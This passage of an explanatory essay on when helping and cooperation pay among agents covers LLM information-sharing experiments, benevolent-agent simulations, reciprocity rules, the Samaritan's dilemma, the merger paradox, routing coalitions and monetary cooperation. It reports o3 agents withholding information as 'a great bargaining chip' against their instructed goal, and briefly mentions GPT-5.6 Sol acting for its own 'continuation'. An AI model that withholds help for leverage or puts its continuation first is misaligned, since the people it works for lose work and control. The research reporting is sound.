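The evidence for the title's claim about capability is weak. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its results (r = 0.16), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

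### Unwilling or confused?

The case for unwillingness is strongest for o3. Agents wrote notes to themselves before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding or leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid senders a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100.

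But some of o3's behaviour looks like confusion. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy anyway. When requests were automated, o3 also submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already had every piece, a failure that withholding information from others can't explain.

The label "unwilling" fits o3-mini even less well. Its notes almost never mentioned withholding, and it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. Its output fell by two thirds when requests were automated, although this should have made its job easier. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it. GPT-5 mini, another supposedly unwilling model, gained more from a three-line explanation of what to do (+99%) than from the bonus (+75%). An agent that understood the job but preferred not to help should have responded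 more to the bonus.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a stated objective doesn't determine a model's behaviour. All eight models received the same instruction to maximise the total, which amounts to α = 1, but their results ranged from 6% to 79% of the maximum.

The wording of a prompt can still matter a lot. Yadav and colleagues cite Piatti and colleagues (2024), who found that language-model agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when prompts asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They also cite Willis and colleagues (2025), who found that different ways of prompting changed the long-run outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

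### Is there a best mixture?

The best weight varied across these experiments. Counting everyone equally worked best for the firebosses and in the prisoner's dilemma, while a weight of 0.4 did much better in Cleanup. When information is free to share, any positive weight should be enough.

Weighing an agent's own interests and others' equally seems the natural starting point if the aim is the highest total benefit and agents can predict how their actions affect others. In the bulldozer example, agents that do this make a loan exactly when it saves more land than it loses. Self-interest becomes useful when agents must learn from a noisy shared reward or need a reason to ask for help. It also protects them from partners that take without giving, though an agent that learns whom to trust can get some of this protection without caring less about everyone.

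A single number for an agent's self-interest may also be too simple. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives learning agents a preference for fair outcomes that is separate from their altruism. In its experiments, altruism led agents to contribute to a common good, fairness led them to do so mutually, and the two together produced high group rewards.

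Agents in a group also don't all need to give their own interests the same weight. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that when all agents share rewards in the same proportions, some often stop learning the individual task and do only the work that benefits the group, whoever their partners are. Groups with varied preferences learned behaviour that worked in more situations.

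But variety among agents doesn't guarantee a better result. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two agents that each balance two goals, which pull their actions in opposite directions. The team scores −1.5625 with the best weighting that both agents can share, −1.5 when each agent has its own suitable weighting, and −1.75 when those weightings are swapped. These weights balance two goals rather than self and others, but a designer who mixes selfish and benevolent agents could also assign weights to the wrong agents.

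## What does helping cost the helper?

A driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road loses time but saves time for everyone behind. Whether the driver also saves time overall depends on how often others do the same. Mohamed and Huhns (1998) simulated this kind of help in *Benevolent Agents* to find out when it is useful and when it does harm.

### Clearing the way

The agents collected boxes scattered over a grid and carried them to drop-off points. Each agent knew where the drop-off points were but had to search for the boxes one cell at a time. It told the others about any box it passed. Once it had a box, it took the shortest path to the nearest drop-off point.

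The agents differed only in what they did when another box blocked that path. An ordinary agent stepped into a random adjacent free cell and tried again. A benevolent agent put its own box down, moved the obstacle off the path, picked its own box up again and carried on.

In one layout, boxes sealed off the drop-off point. Ordinary agents picked up seven boxes but delivered none, while benevolent agents delivered all 31 in 308 moves. Mohamed and Huhns also ran each type of agent three times on each of three other layouts. The table gives the total moves in each run.

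| Layout | Ordinary agents | Benevolent agents | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 boxes, some in the way | 558, 628, 544 | 409, 472, 423 | −142 |
| 21 boxes, 3 agents | 243, 224, 189 | 258, 208, 268 | +26 |
| 3 boxes, 21 agents | 187, 121, 117 | 167, 123, 130 | −2 |

The saving of 142 moves looks real, because every benevolent run was shorter than every ordinary one. But benevolent agents picked up and put down boxes about 27 more times per run, so the net saving was roughly 115 operations if handling a box takes as long as moving one cell.

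The extra 26 moves in the layout with three agents could easily be due to chance. In the layout with three boxes, no agent had to move an obstacle, so both types of agent behaved identically, yet individual runs ranged from 117 to 187 moves. Each average covers only three runs, which is too few to detect a difference of 26 moves. Still, a loss is plausible when only three agents share the floor, since few others will use the path a helper clears.

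Every agent in a run was of the same type and the table gives only the group's total moves, so the experiment can't show what a helper loses when others don't help. Mohamed and Huhns argue, without simulating it, that benevolence does harm when an agent spends all its time helping and never gets to its own goals, or when it is the only one in its society willing to help.

### The lone helper

In a later simulation of mattresses on a road, removing a mattress took 10 time steps and driving around it took 5. A lone helper who removed one therefore lost 5 steps, while each driver behind saved 5.

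Imagine ten streets with a mattress on each. Every driver lives on a different street, is the only one who might clear it, and has to drive through all ten. The delay for each driver depends on how many of them clear their street:

| Drivers who clear their street | Delay for each of them | Delay for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 |
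| 10 | 10 | – |

If only one driver moves its mattress, that driver is delayed for 55 steps, 5 more than if nobody had helped, but the group's total delay falls from 500 steps to 460. With two helpers, each helper breaks even, and with three or more, everyone is better off than if nobody had helped. But whatever the others do, a driver saves 5 steps by leaving its own mattress where it is, so this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

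When Mohamed and Huhns varied the share of helpers on their simulated road, the average travel time fell sharply once more than about 20% of drivers helped but barely improved beyond 50%. That average includes helpers and non-helpers, so it could fall even if the helpers themselves were losing time.

The helpers stopped removing mattresses when they were about to be late themselves, so they didn't spend all their time on others. When mattresses appeared very often, many helpers stopped for this reason, and new mattresses replaced the old ones before many drivers could benefit. Groups of helpers were then no faster than groups without helpers.

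### How often must a favour come back?

Drivers on a road help whoever comes next. In other settings, an agent helps one particular partner, which may or may not return the favour. If a favour costs the helper 2 and gives the recipient 5, and the recipient returns it in kind with probability p, the helper expects to gain

5p − 2.

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.4. The group gains 3 from every favour whether or not it is returned, so when p is below 0.4 the group gains while the helper loses on average. A benevolent agent that expects nothing back would help if 5α > 2, so its benevolence weight α must also be greater than 0.4. Either expected repayment or concern for others can therefore be reason enough to help, but only repayment makes up for the helper's loss.

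An agent that can remember its partners doesn't need such a high rate of repayment. Suppose it could exchange up to ten favours with each partner, and a share q of partners always repay while the rest never do. If it helps everyone every time, it expects 10(5q − 2) per partner and needs q to be above 0.4. If it drops any partner that fails to return the first favour, it gains 30 from each partner that repays and loses only 2 to each that doesn't. It then comes out ahead if

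30q > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/16.

So a simple filter lets helpers prosper even when more than nine in ten of their partners are exploiters.

In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996), Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo simulated four types of agent (solitary, parasite, selfish and social) that differed in how far they looked after themselves and whether they gave help. Groups of social agents, which both gave and asked for help, could tolerate exploiters without serious damage. The researchers then made helping riskier in *Help Under Risky Conditions* (1996), where they varied the amount of resources, the point at which agents offered help, and the ratio of exploiters to social agents. The social strategy held up in most of these conditions.

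Mohamed and Huhns report, as one result of this work, that a lack of filters against exploiters endangers a society of helpers more than the exploiters themselves do. That fits the arithmetic above, where the same exploiters ruin an agent that helps everyone but barely affect one that remembers past interactions. Some exploiters are more harmful than others, and *Coexisting agents* (2001), a later report on these simulations, describes how the danger from each kind depends on the environment.

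### Sen's rule for returning favours

The best-known way to return favours is tit-for-tat, where an agent cooperates at first and then does whatever its partner did last time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in the 1980s that it does well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, objected that it ignores how much a favour demands of the helper. If A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks for a two-hour lift to the airport, B must agree under tit-for-tat. The strategy also assumes that both sides give and receive in every exchange, whereas in practice one agent usually helps and the other benefits.

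Sen's agents keep a balance for each partner instead. The balance, B, is what the agent has saved through that partner's help minus what it has spent on helping that partner. When the partner asks for a favour that would cost the agent C, the agent agrees with probability

1 / (1 + exp((C − βM − B)/τ)),

where M is the average cost of the agent's own tasks. The constant β sets how generous the agent is to strangers, and τ sets how gradually its willingness changes.

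With the values Sen used (β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75) and an average task cost of 4, an agent has a 50% chance of doing a stranger a favour that costs 2. That chance drops to about 2% if the partner owes the agent 3, and rises to about 98% if the agent owes the partner 3. The random element matters because if every agent waited for another to help first, none would start.

Sen tested the rule on agents that delivered packages from a shared depot along four roads. An agent could ask another agent about to leave on the same road to take its package too. Agents that always helped travelled about a third less than agents that never helped. Agents that used Sen's rule did almost as well, because after enough exchanges they nearly always helped each other.

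Sen then added selfish agents, which asked for help but never gave it. When 25 of the 100 agents were selfish, the selfish agents did best if each agent had only a few packages to deliver, while the reciprocating agents did best if each had many.

The reason is that a selfish agent can exploit each partner only a limited number of times. Suppose there are 25 selfish agents and 75 reciprocating agents, and each reciprocator does one free favour for every new partner. As before, the giver loses 2 and the recipient gains 5. A selfish agent collects 75 × 5 = 375 and then nothing more. A reciprocator loses 25 × 2 = 50 to the selfish agents but gains 3 each time it trades favours with another reciprocator. It overtakes the selfish agent after (375 + 50)/3, or about 142, trades, which is roughly two with each of the other 74 reciprocators. Agents that expect to meet only once or twice can't rely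 on catching up this way.

Helpers may also misjudge how likely a partner is to repay. In nine experiments, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) had people play games of cooperation with either another person or an AI agent. The nearly 2,000 participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people but exploited them more than they exploited people, according to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. An agent that learned about repayment from how people treat each other would therefore overestimate how often people will repay it.

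### When help makes the recipient careless

Sen's agents needed help because of where their packages had to go. In other cases, a recipient can influence how much help it needs, and it may take less care if it knows help will come. The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*.

Suppose robot B has a job worth 10 to it. B can charge its battery beforehand, which lowers its payoff by 2. If B doesn't charge, it breaks down halfway, and robot A can rescue it, which lowers A's payoff by 4. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

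| | A never rescues | A rescues if needed |
|---|---|---|
| **B charges** | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| **B doesn't charge** | 0, 0 | −4, 10 |

If A is selfish, B knows that A won't rescue it, so B charges and the total is 8. If A's benevolence weight α is above 0.4, A will rescue a stranded B, because 10α is then greater than 4. A selfish B that knows this stops charging. A then loses 4 on every shift, B gains 2 and the total falls to 6. Benevolence here harms both the helper and the group, even though each rescue, taken alone, does more good than harm.

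A could threaten to leave B stranded. If A did so once and B charged from then on, the group would lose 6 on that shift and gain 2 on each later one, breaking even after three more shifts. But once B is stranded, a benevolent A does better on that shift by rescuing it, so B has no reason to believe the threat. ProMarket, an economics publication, explains that helpers need the courage to hold back to avoid lasting harm to themselves. It adds that recipients can suffer too, as they lose self-reliance and need more and more help.

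B gains 2 by skipping the charge and A loses 4, so B would charge anyway if it cared enough about A to give A's losses a weight of more than 1/2. Sescon shows in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* that the dilemma arises only if help replaces the recipient's own effort. If A offered a tool that works only on a charged robot, that help would give B another reason to charge.

*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that altruism alone doesn't explain Buchanan's dilemma, and that the helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. In the battery example, A wants B to charge simply because a rescue costs more than a charge. If both cost 2, the total would be 8 either way, so a fully benevolent A would have nothing to regret. It would face a dilemma only if it minded helping B and getting nothing back.

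### Language models that gave away their energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a small economy in which language models can help each other at the risk of their own shutdown. Five models start with a supply of energy and pay for every token they write. The cost of a call is

0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size),

with size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. Each day, a model can try to answer an exam question for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 units, give energy to another model, or do nothing. A model whose energy reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation can restart it.

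Hansen and colleagues instructed all the models to stay active. In one condition, they also instructed each model to maximise its own energy, and in the other, to maximise the total energy of all five. They ran each condition five times for 30 days.

| Model | Days active, own energy | Days active, total energy | Share of actions spent donating, total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
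| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

When each model pursued its own energy, none donated and the three small models never shut down. Under the shared goal, Gemma4-E4B shut down in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. Almost all donations went to the two large models, which gained 10.4 active days between them. The small models lost 7.4, so the group gained only three active days out of a possible 150.

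The donations also seem to have been a poor way to pursue the stated goal. Moving energy between models doesn't change the total, so a donation raises it only if the recipient later earns more than it spends. Under the shared goal, Qwen3-8B earned about 45 units from jobs for every 100 it spent, and Qwen3.5-9B about 36. Each donation also took a day when the donor could have worked. In the other condition, Gemma4-E4B earned 139 units for every 100 it spent.

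The large models didn't become idle when help was available, so this wasn't a case of the Samaritan's dilemma. Qwen3-8B did nothing on 9% of its turns under the shared goal and 10% otherwise, while Qwen3.5-9B did nothing on 16% and 14%. They kept running out of energy because they wrote more and used more energy per token. When Hansen and colleagues made every model use the same energy per token, none shut down and none donated. This suggests the models gave energy to rescue others rather than to even out their supplies.

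There were only five runs, and the results varied a lot between them. The models were also small, and different prompt wording could change their behaviour. But stronger models can make similar sacrifices, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for its "continuation" in the experiments by Perrault and Wilder.

### What protection costs

Filters and balances protect a helper, but they also stop some worthwhile help. In the example with ten favours, an agent that wrongly turns away a partner who would always have repaid gives up 30, as much as it would lose by doing a single favour for each of fifteen exploiters. An agent with a cautious filter therefore gives up a lot if agents meet often and most of them are honest.

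Sen's reciprocating agents occasionally refused requests that would have lowered the group's total cost, because the partner already owed them too much. Tit-for-tat agents kept helping in such cases, and their average cost was less than 5% lower. But some of them did far more work than others, so an agent that cared about its own workload might still prefer Sen's rule.

Debts can also lead to wasteful favours. If A owes B a favour, B may ask A to do a task that B could have done itself at lower cost. Sen prevented this in his experiments by allowing requests only when they benefited the group. He also assumed that both agents agree on the cost of a favour, since a partner that exaggerates its costs could claim too much in return.

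Agents could catch exploiters sooner by warning each other about them. Sen's agents did not share their balances, which let a selfish agent exploit one victim after another. But shared warnings are useful only if they are true. Sen (2002) later gave agents a way to learn how far to trust others, and it withstood deception by selfish agents acting alone or together.

### Paying to make others cooperate

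Agents can also try to change exploiters by punishing them. Imagine a group of ten agents in which each has one chance per round to do a favour. The helper loses 2 and the recipient gains 5, so if six agents help, the group gains 18. If the others punish an agent for refusing, the punishers lose 1 and the target loses 3. Refusing saves an agent only 2, so an agent that expects punishment does better by helping.

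If two of the four refusers give in and two hold out, eight favours bring in 24 and two punishments destroy 8. Cooperation rises from 60% to 80%, but the group's gain falls from 18 to 16. The group gains more than it did before only if at least nine agents help. If all ten help, nobody has to be punished, so the group gains the full 30, less the effort of keeping watch.

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and colleagues found a similar gap among people. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some could pay 1 unit to take 4 from the other player. This option increased cooperation but did not raise the average payoff, and the players who earned the most tended to punish the least. Punishing evidently used up some of the gain from cooperation.

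Rewards can have the same problem if they are expensive to administer. Suppose each helper adds 3 to the group's welfare. An institution can raise the number of helpers from six to nine by spending 3 on checks and bonuses that are lost to the group, and from nine to ten by spending another 5. The group's net gain rises from 18 to 24 at nine helpers, then falls to 22 at ten, so the policy that produces the most cooperation doesn't produce the highest welfare.

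In 2024 Han, Duong and Perc examined this difference in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. In their mathematical models, agents tend to copy others that do better, and either the agents or an institution provides incentives to cooperate. They measured welfare as the population's total payoff after subtracting all the costs of those incentives. The incentives that produced the most cooperation were often not the ones that produced the most welfare.

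A bonus that only moves money from one agent to another costs the payer but not the group as a whole. For example, Yadav and colleagues paid bonuses for sharing information, which raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. With four pieces of information per task and a tenth of the task's value paid for each, the bonuses took at most 40% of the value produced if agents sent only what was needed. Whoever paid them would have kept the equivalent of at least 60 tasks, compared with 34 without the bonuses.

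## Can an agreement hurt the agents who make it?

An agreement can leave the agents who make it worse off, even if they all understand the situation and keep their word. Agents outside the agreement may choose differently once they expect the parties to act together, and their reaction can harm the parties more than cooperation helps them. If nobody else responded, an agreement that all the parties kept could not leave them worse off, because they could always agree to carry on as before.

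### Two firms that merge

Economists call the standard example the merger paradox. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, studied firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to make. Suppose three firms have no costs, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If the other firms make R between them, a firm that makes q earns

q × (1 − R − q),

which is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. When all three firms follow this rule, each makes 1/4 and the price is 1/4. If two firms merge, the market has only two sellers, and each of them makes 1/3.

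| Who acts together | Total output | Price | Each party earns | The outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 (0.063) | – |
| Two firms | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 (0.056) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| All three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 (0.083) | – |

Together, the two firms earned 2/16 (0.125) before the merger but earn only 1/9 (0.111) after it. The outsider only increases its output, and its profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

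Salant and colleagues divide the change into two steps. Separate firms ignore how their extra output lowers the price their rivals get. Merged firms take this effect on each other into account, so they cut back. If the outsider still produced 1/4, the pair would cut its output from 1/2 to 3/8 and earn 9/64 (0.141), a gain of 0.016. But the outsider responds to the pair's cut by raising its output to 1/3. The pair then reduces its own output to 1/3, and this second step costs it 0.030.

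The pair can't avoid the loss by promising to keep making 1/2, because the outsider has no reason to believe the promise. If the outsider made 1/4 in response, the pair would earn more by cutting to 3/8. Salant and colleagues note that a merged firm would never lose by merging if it could fix its output before the outsiders chose theirs. In this example, such a firm would choose 1/2 and neither gain nor lose from the merger.

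### How many have to join

Suppose k out of n firms merge. Separately, they earn k/(n + 1)² in total. After the merger they count as one of n − k + 1 sellers and earn 1/(n − k + 2)². The merger therefore pays only if

(n + 1)² > k(n − k + 2)².

For a merger of two or more firms, the two sides are equal at k = [2n + 3 − √(4n + 5)]/2.

| Firms in the market | Break-even size | Fewest that gain by merging |
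|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 17 |
| 100 | 91.4 | 92 |

In any market of this kind, a merger of less than 80% of the firms always loses money. The break-even share is exactly 80% when there are five firms and four of them merge. It approaches 100% as the number of firms grows, so even a merger of 98% of the firms loses money if there are several thousand of them.

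An agreement that loses money can lose more as members join. In a market of twelve firms, the combined loss from a merger grows until seven firms have joined, and the merger becomes profitable only when a tenth joins.

When all three firms in the first example merge, each gains, but each would earn even more, 1/9 instead of 1/12, if it left and the other two stayed merged. Those two would then have good reason to split up, since they would earn 1/18 each together and 1/16 each separately. The firm that left would also earn 1/16 after the split, so if it foresees this, it does better to stay.

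Some mergers save money in other ways. If each firm pays a fixed cost to keep its plant open, a merged pair can close one plant. In the three-firm example, the merger pays if closing the plant saves more than 1/72, a little over a fifth of what each firm earned before paying the fixed cost.

The outsider's reaction hurts the pair here because the firms choose quantities. Suppose instead that three firms sell slightly different products and choose prices. Each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus a quarter of the sum of the other two prices. Separate firms charge 0.67 and earn 0.444 each. If two of them merge, they raise their prices to 0.78, because a customer who leaves one may buy from the other. The outsider responds by raising its own price to 0.70, which sends some customers back to the pair. Each merged firm then earns 0.459, more than it would if the outsider had not reacted.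 The outsider gains the most, earning 0.484.

Salant and colleagues leave open how to interpret their result. Firms may not choose quantities in this way. Or they may, and some mergers lose money, as many early in the twentieth century apparently did. Or executives may foresee the losses and avoid such mergers, in which case the paradox would explain why some agreements are never made.

### Coalitions on the road

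Travellers can form coalitions too. In this research, a coalition is a group whose coordinator assigns routes to minimise the members' total travel cost. The research uses congestion games in which a large user can split its traffic among several routes.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the price of collusion to measure how much coalitions can harm everyone taken together. Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* describes it as the worst-case ratio of the total cost in equilibrium after coalitions form to the total cost before. Across all games, this ratio has no upper limit. If the two robots in the block-passing game form a coalition and their exchange delays a third robot, the total cost can rise by any amount, depending on how long that robot has to wait.

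Coalitions do much better on parallel roads between two places. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) gives an example with two roads. The long road takes 10 + x minutes and the short one takes 1 + 10x, where x is the share of all traffic on that road. The table shows average travel times when some drivers form a coalition and the rest drive independently.

| Share of drivers in the coalition | Members (min) | Independent drivers (min) |
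|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.09 |
| 10% | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| 50% | 9.36 | 8.27 |
| 100% | 8.25 | – |

The coordinator sends some members the long way because each car it takes off the short road speeds up the members who stay there. A coalition of up to 10% has no effect, because independent drivers on the long road switch to the short one and replace every car the coordinator removed. Larger coalitions have an effect because no independent drivers are left on the long road to switch.

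Wan proves that coalitions of drivers on parallel roads benefit everyone if they change the traffic at all, provided that delays rise at a steady or increasing rate as traffic grows. Independent drivers do at least as well as any coalition, and small coalitions do at least as well as large ones.

This result compares coalitions with a population of entirely independent drivers. But if some users already control a lot of traffic, a new coalition can hurt its own members. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) has an example on the same two roads that shows this when read in reverse. One shipper has half of all the traffic, and two small shippers have a quarter each. The small shippers' trips average 8.25 minutes, and the large shipper's average 9.17.

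Suppose the small shippers merge. If the large one didn't react, they would move more of their traffic to the long road and their average would fall to 8.02 minutes. But this makes the short road faster, so the large shipper moves some of its traffic there. In the end, everyone's average is 8.45 minutes. The merged shippers are slower than before and their rival is much faster. (Wan prints a slightly lower cost for the merged shippers than these delay formulas imply, but they lose either way.)

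The merger also reduces the average for all traffic from 8.71 to 8.45 minutes, so the group benefits even though the merging parties do worse. Wan describes the same effect in reverse, with a shipper that gains by splitting its traffic between two deputies who decide independently.

### When independent drivers fill the gap

Drivers can lose by forming a coalition even when the other drivers act independently, if the two groups have different routes to choose from. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, found cases where competitors that combine do worse despite their greater market power. In one, as Wan describes it, two groups travel between different places, and a coalition within one group raises both its own average cost and the total cost.

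Suppose, for example, that a bridge takes 1 minute to cross for every thousand cars that use it. Town A's 5,000 cars can instead take a 12-minute detour, and town B's 10,000 cars can take a separate 10-minute detour. If all drivers choose independently, all of A's cars and 5,000 of B's use the bridge, and every trip takes 10 minutes.

Now A's drivers form a coalition. If B's drivers stayed where they were, A's coordinator would send 1,500 cars on the detour, and A's average would fall to 9.55 minutes. But each car that A takes off the bridge makes room for one from B. Traffic settles with 2,000 of A's cars on the bridge, 3,000 on the detour and 3,000 more of B's cars on the bridge. The bridge still takes 10 minutes and B's average hasn't changed, but A's average has risen to 11.2 minutes, so the coalition has slowed its own members without helping anyone.

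Cominetti and colleagues prove that this kind of loss doesn't occur when the competitors are completely symmetric. Huang shows that when all users share one origin and one destination, a merger among users that are already large can't raise the total delay if two conditions hold. Delays must grow linearly with traffic, and the network must be "well-designed", meaning that as total traffic grows, the best routing never takes traffic off any road. If either condition fails, a merger can raise the total delay. Huang constructs an example with three parallel roads whose delays are not linear.

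If everyone joins a single coalition, no outsiders remain to react, and the total cost is as low as possible. The members still have to divide that cost so that no one leaves. Blocq and Orda (2013), in *Coalitions in Routing Games*, ask which agreements hold if a group that leaves must expect everyone else to respond in the way that harms it most. On parallel roads, the most harmful response is for the others to act as selfish, independent drivers.

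In the two-road example, a coalition of everyone puts half the traffic on each road, for an average trip of 8.25 minutes. If a group with half the traffic left, the best average it could guarantee itself would be 9.36 minutes. The group would therefore stay if the agreement split every user's traffic evenly between the roads, but it would leave if the agreement sent all its traffic the long way, which takes 10.5 minutes. Blocq and Orda prove that on parallel roads, no group has reason to leave an agreement in which all users divide their traffic in the same proportions.

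### Governments that tax savings

The firms and drivers cared only about themselves. *Policy Cooperation Among Benevolent Governments May Be Undesirable* (Kehoe, 1989) gives a simple counterexample to the belief that benevolent governments should cooperate. It relates the counterexample to time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to announce in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

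Taxes on savings can illustrate the problem. Suppose two identical countries each need to raise 6 units per household for public services. A household earns wages of 20 and has another 10, which it can spend now or save. Savings grow to 15 and can move freely between the countries. Each unit raised from wages costs households 1.5, because a wage tax discourages work. A tax on savings wastes nothing once people have saved. Events then follow in this order:

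1. Households decide whether to save.
2. The governments set their taxes, each wanting its own households to have as much as possible.
3. Households with savings choose where to invest them.

If the governments compete, neither can keep a tax on savings, because the other would set a slightly lower one, attract all the savings and use the revenue to reduce its wage tax. Both therefore tax only wages, which costs each household 9. Households expect this, so they save and end up with 15 + 20 − 9 = 26.

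If the governments cooperate, households can't avoid a tax on savings by moving them elsewhere. Once people have saved, taking 6 from each household's savings would leave it with 15 − 6 + 20 = 29, so governments that care about households would impose that tax. But a saver would then keep only 9 out of 15, less than the 10 it could have spent at the start. Households foresee this and don't save. With no savings to tax, the governments have to tax wages anyway, and each household ends up with 10 + 20 − 9 = 21.

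The governments' benevolence is part of the problem, because they tax savings to spare households the waste of a wage tax. They need a way to make binding promises. If they could promise households to take no more than 4 from savings, a saver would keep 11. Raising the other 2 from wages would cost 3, and each household would have 28, more than under competition.

A counterexample shows only that cooperation can do harm, and tax models differ on how often it does. In *Is Tax Policy Coordination Necessary?*, Kollintzas, Philippopoulos and Vassilatos conclude that it is. Their two-country growth model also assumes that governments can't bind themselves, but there it is the lack of cooperation that leads to degenerate outcomes.

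### Central banks that expand together

*Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive* (Rogoff, 1985) raises the same issue for central banks. *Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?* (Carraro and Giavazzi, 1988) restates Rogoff's argument in a model of two countries, each with a union, a central bank and many firms.

The unions first fix wages for the coming period, based on the prices they expect. The banks then decide how much money to issue. Each bank wants stable prices but also employment above its normal level. If it issues more money than the unions expected, prices rise and labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people.

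A bank that expands the money supply alone weakens its currency, which makes imports more expensive and raises consumer prices further. This discourages it from expanding. If both banks expand together, the exchange rate stays the same, so each gets the extra jobs with a smaller rise in prices. Cooperation therefore makes expanding more tempting. The unions know this and demand higher wages in advance, which cancels the effect on jobs and leaves only the higher prices.

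Suppose each bank wants employment 2% above normal. Its loss is the square of the shortfall from this target plus the square of the rise in consumer prices, both in percent. An extra 1% of employment raises prices by 0.5% if the banks expand together and by 1% if one expands alone. The unions expect prices to rise until a bank gains nothing by expanding further. With cooperation, this happens when 0.5 times the price rise equals the shortfall of 2, so prices rise by 4%. Without cooperation, the multiplier is 1, so prices rise by 2%.

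| | Banks cooperate | Banks don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Unions expect cooperation** | 20 | 22.2 |
| **Unions expect no cooperation** | 7.2 | 8 |

If the banks do what the unions expect, each loses 2² + 4² = 20 with cooperation and 2² + 2² = 8 without it. The claim that cooperation is counterproductive is based on this comparison.

### Carraro and Giavazzi's reply

Carraro and Giavazzi object that the 8 is not an equilibrium. In both rows of the table, each bank loses less if the two cooperate. If the unions expected no cooperation and set low wages, the banks would cooperate anyway and cut their loss from 8 to 7.2. The unions know this, so they expect cooperation, and the only equilibrium is the 20. Rogoff's comparison is therefore misleading as advice to a central bank deciding whether to cooperate today.

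Carraro and Giavazzi accept that both banks would be better off with a loss of 8. To achieve this, the banks would have to make cooperation impossible before the unions set wages, for instance by cancelling routine international meetings. But Carraro and Giavazzi argue that banks able to bind themselves in this way could do even better by promising not to surprise the unions. Prices would then stay stable and the loss would be 4. They conclude that cooperation is either unavoidable or irrelevant.

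Cooperation does help when shocks hit the economy after wages are set, because banks respond to a shared shock better together. In the example, productivity shocks add 0.8 times their variance to the expected loss with cooperation and 0.89 times without it. This difference is small compared with the gap between the losses when there are no shocks, which are 20 with cooperation and 8 without it. Cooperation therefore becomes better only if the shocks have a standard deviation of more than 11.6%. If the banks wanted only 0.5% more employment, the temptation would be weaker and the threshold would be 2.9%.

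The reply doesn't cover every case. Carraro and Giavazzi say cooperation between central banks could still backfire if each country's government set its budget at the same time without cooperating with its bank, or if only some of many similar countries cooperated.

### Being expected to cooperate

Carraro and Giavazzi's point also applies to the other examples. The table shows how the parties do in three situations.

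| Parties | No agreement, and none expected | Agreement that nobody expected | Agreement that others expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms (joint profit) | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 |
| Two small shippers (minutes) | 8.25 | 8.02 | 8.45 |
| Town A's drivers (minutes) | 10 | 9.55 | 11.2 |
| Two governments (household income) | 26 | 29 | 21 |
| Two central banks (loss of each) | 8 | 7.2 | 20 |

In every row, the parties do best in the middle column and worst in the last one. Acting together helps them as long as others don't change their choices. They lose because others change their choices when they know or expect that the parties will cooperate. An agreement therefore can't hurt its makers in this way if everyone else has already made choices they can't change. But parties can't keep surprising the same outsiders, since households and unions that have been surprised once will expect cooperation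 next time.

Rogoff's and Kehoe's warnings therefore still hold as advice about what to set up in advance. A central bank that can coordinate with other central banks after wages are set should do so, yet it may be better off if everyone knows beforehand that it can't. Carraro and Giavazzi's claim that this is irrelevant assumes that anyone who can rule out cooperation can also make the better promise, which is about future policy. That seems too strong, because outsiders may find it much easier to check that cooperation is ruled out. Unions can see whether central bankers hold meetings, but they can't inspect next year's monetary policy. Similarly, the maker of two trading programs could more easily show rivals that the programs can't exchange messages than prove how much each will sell in every future market.

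## Who outside the group pays for its cooperation?

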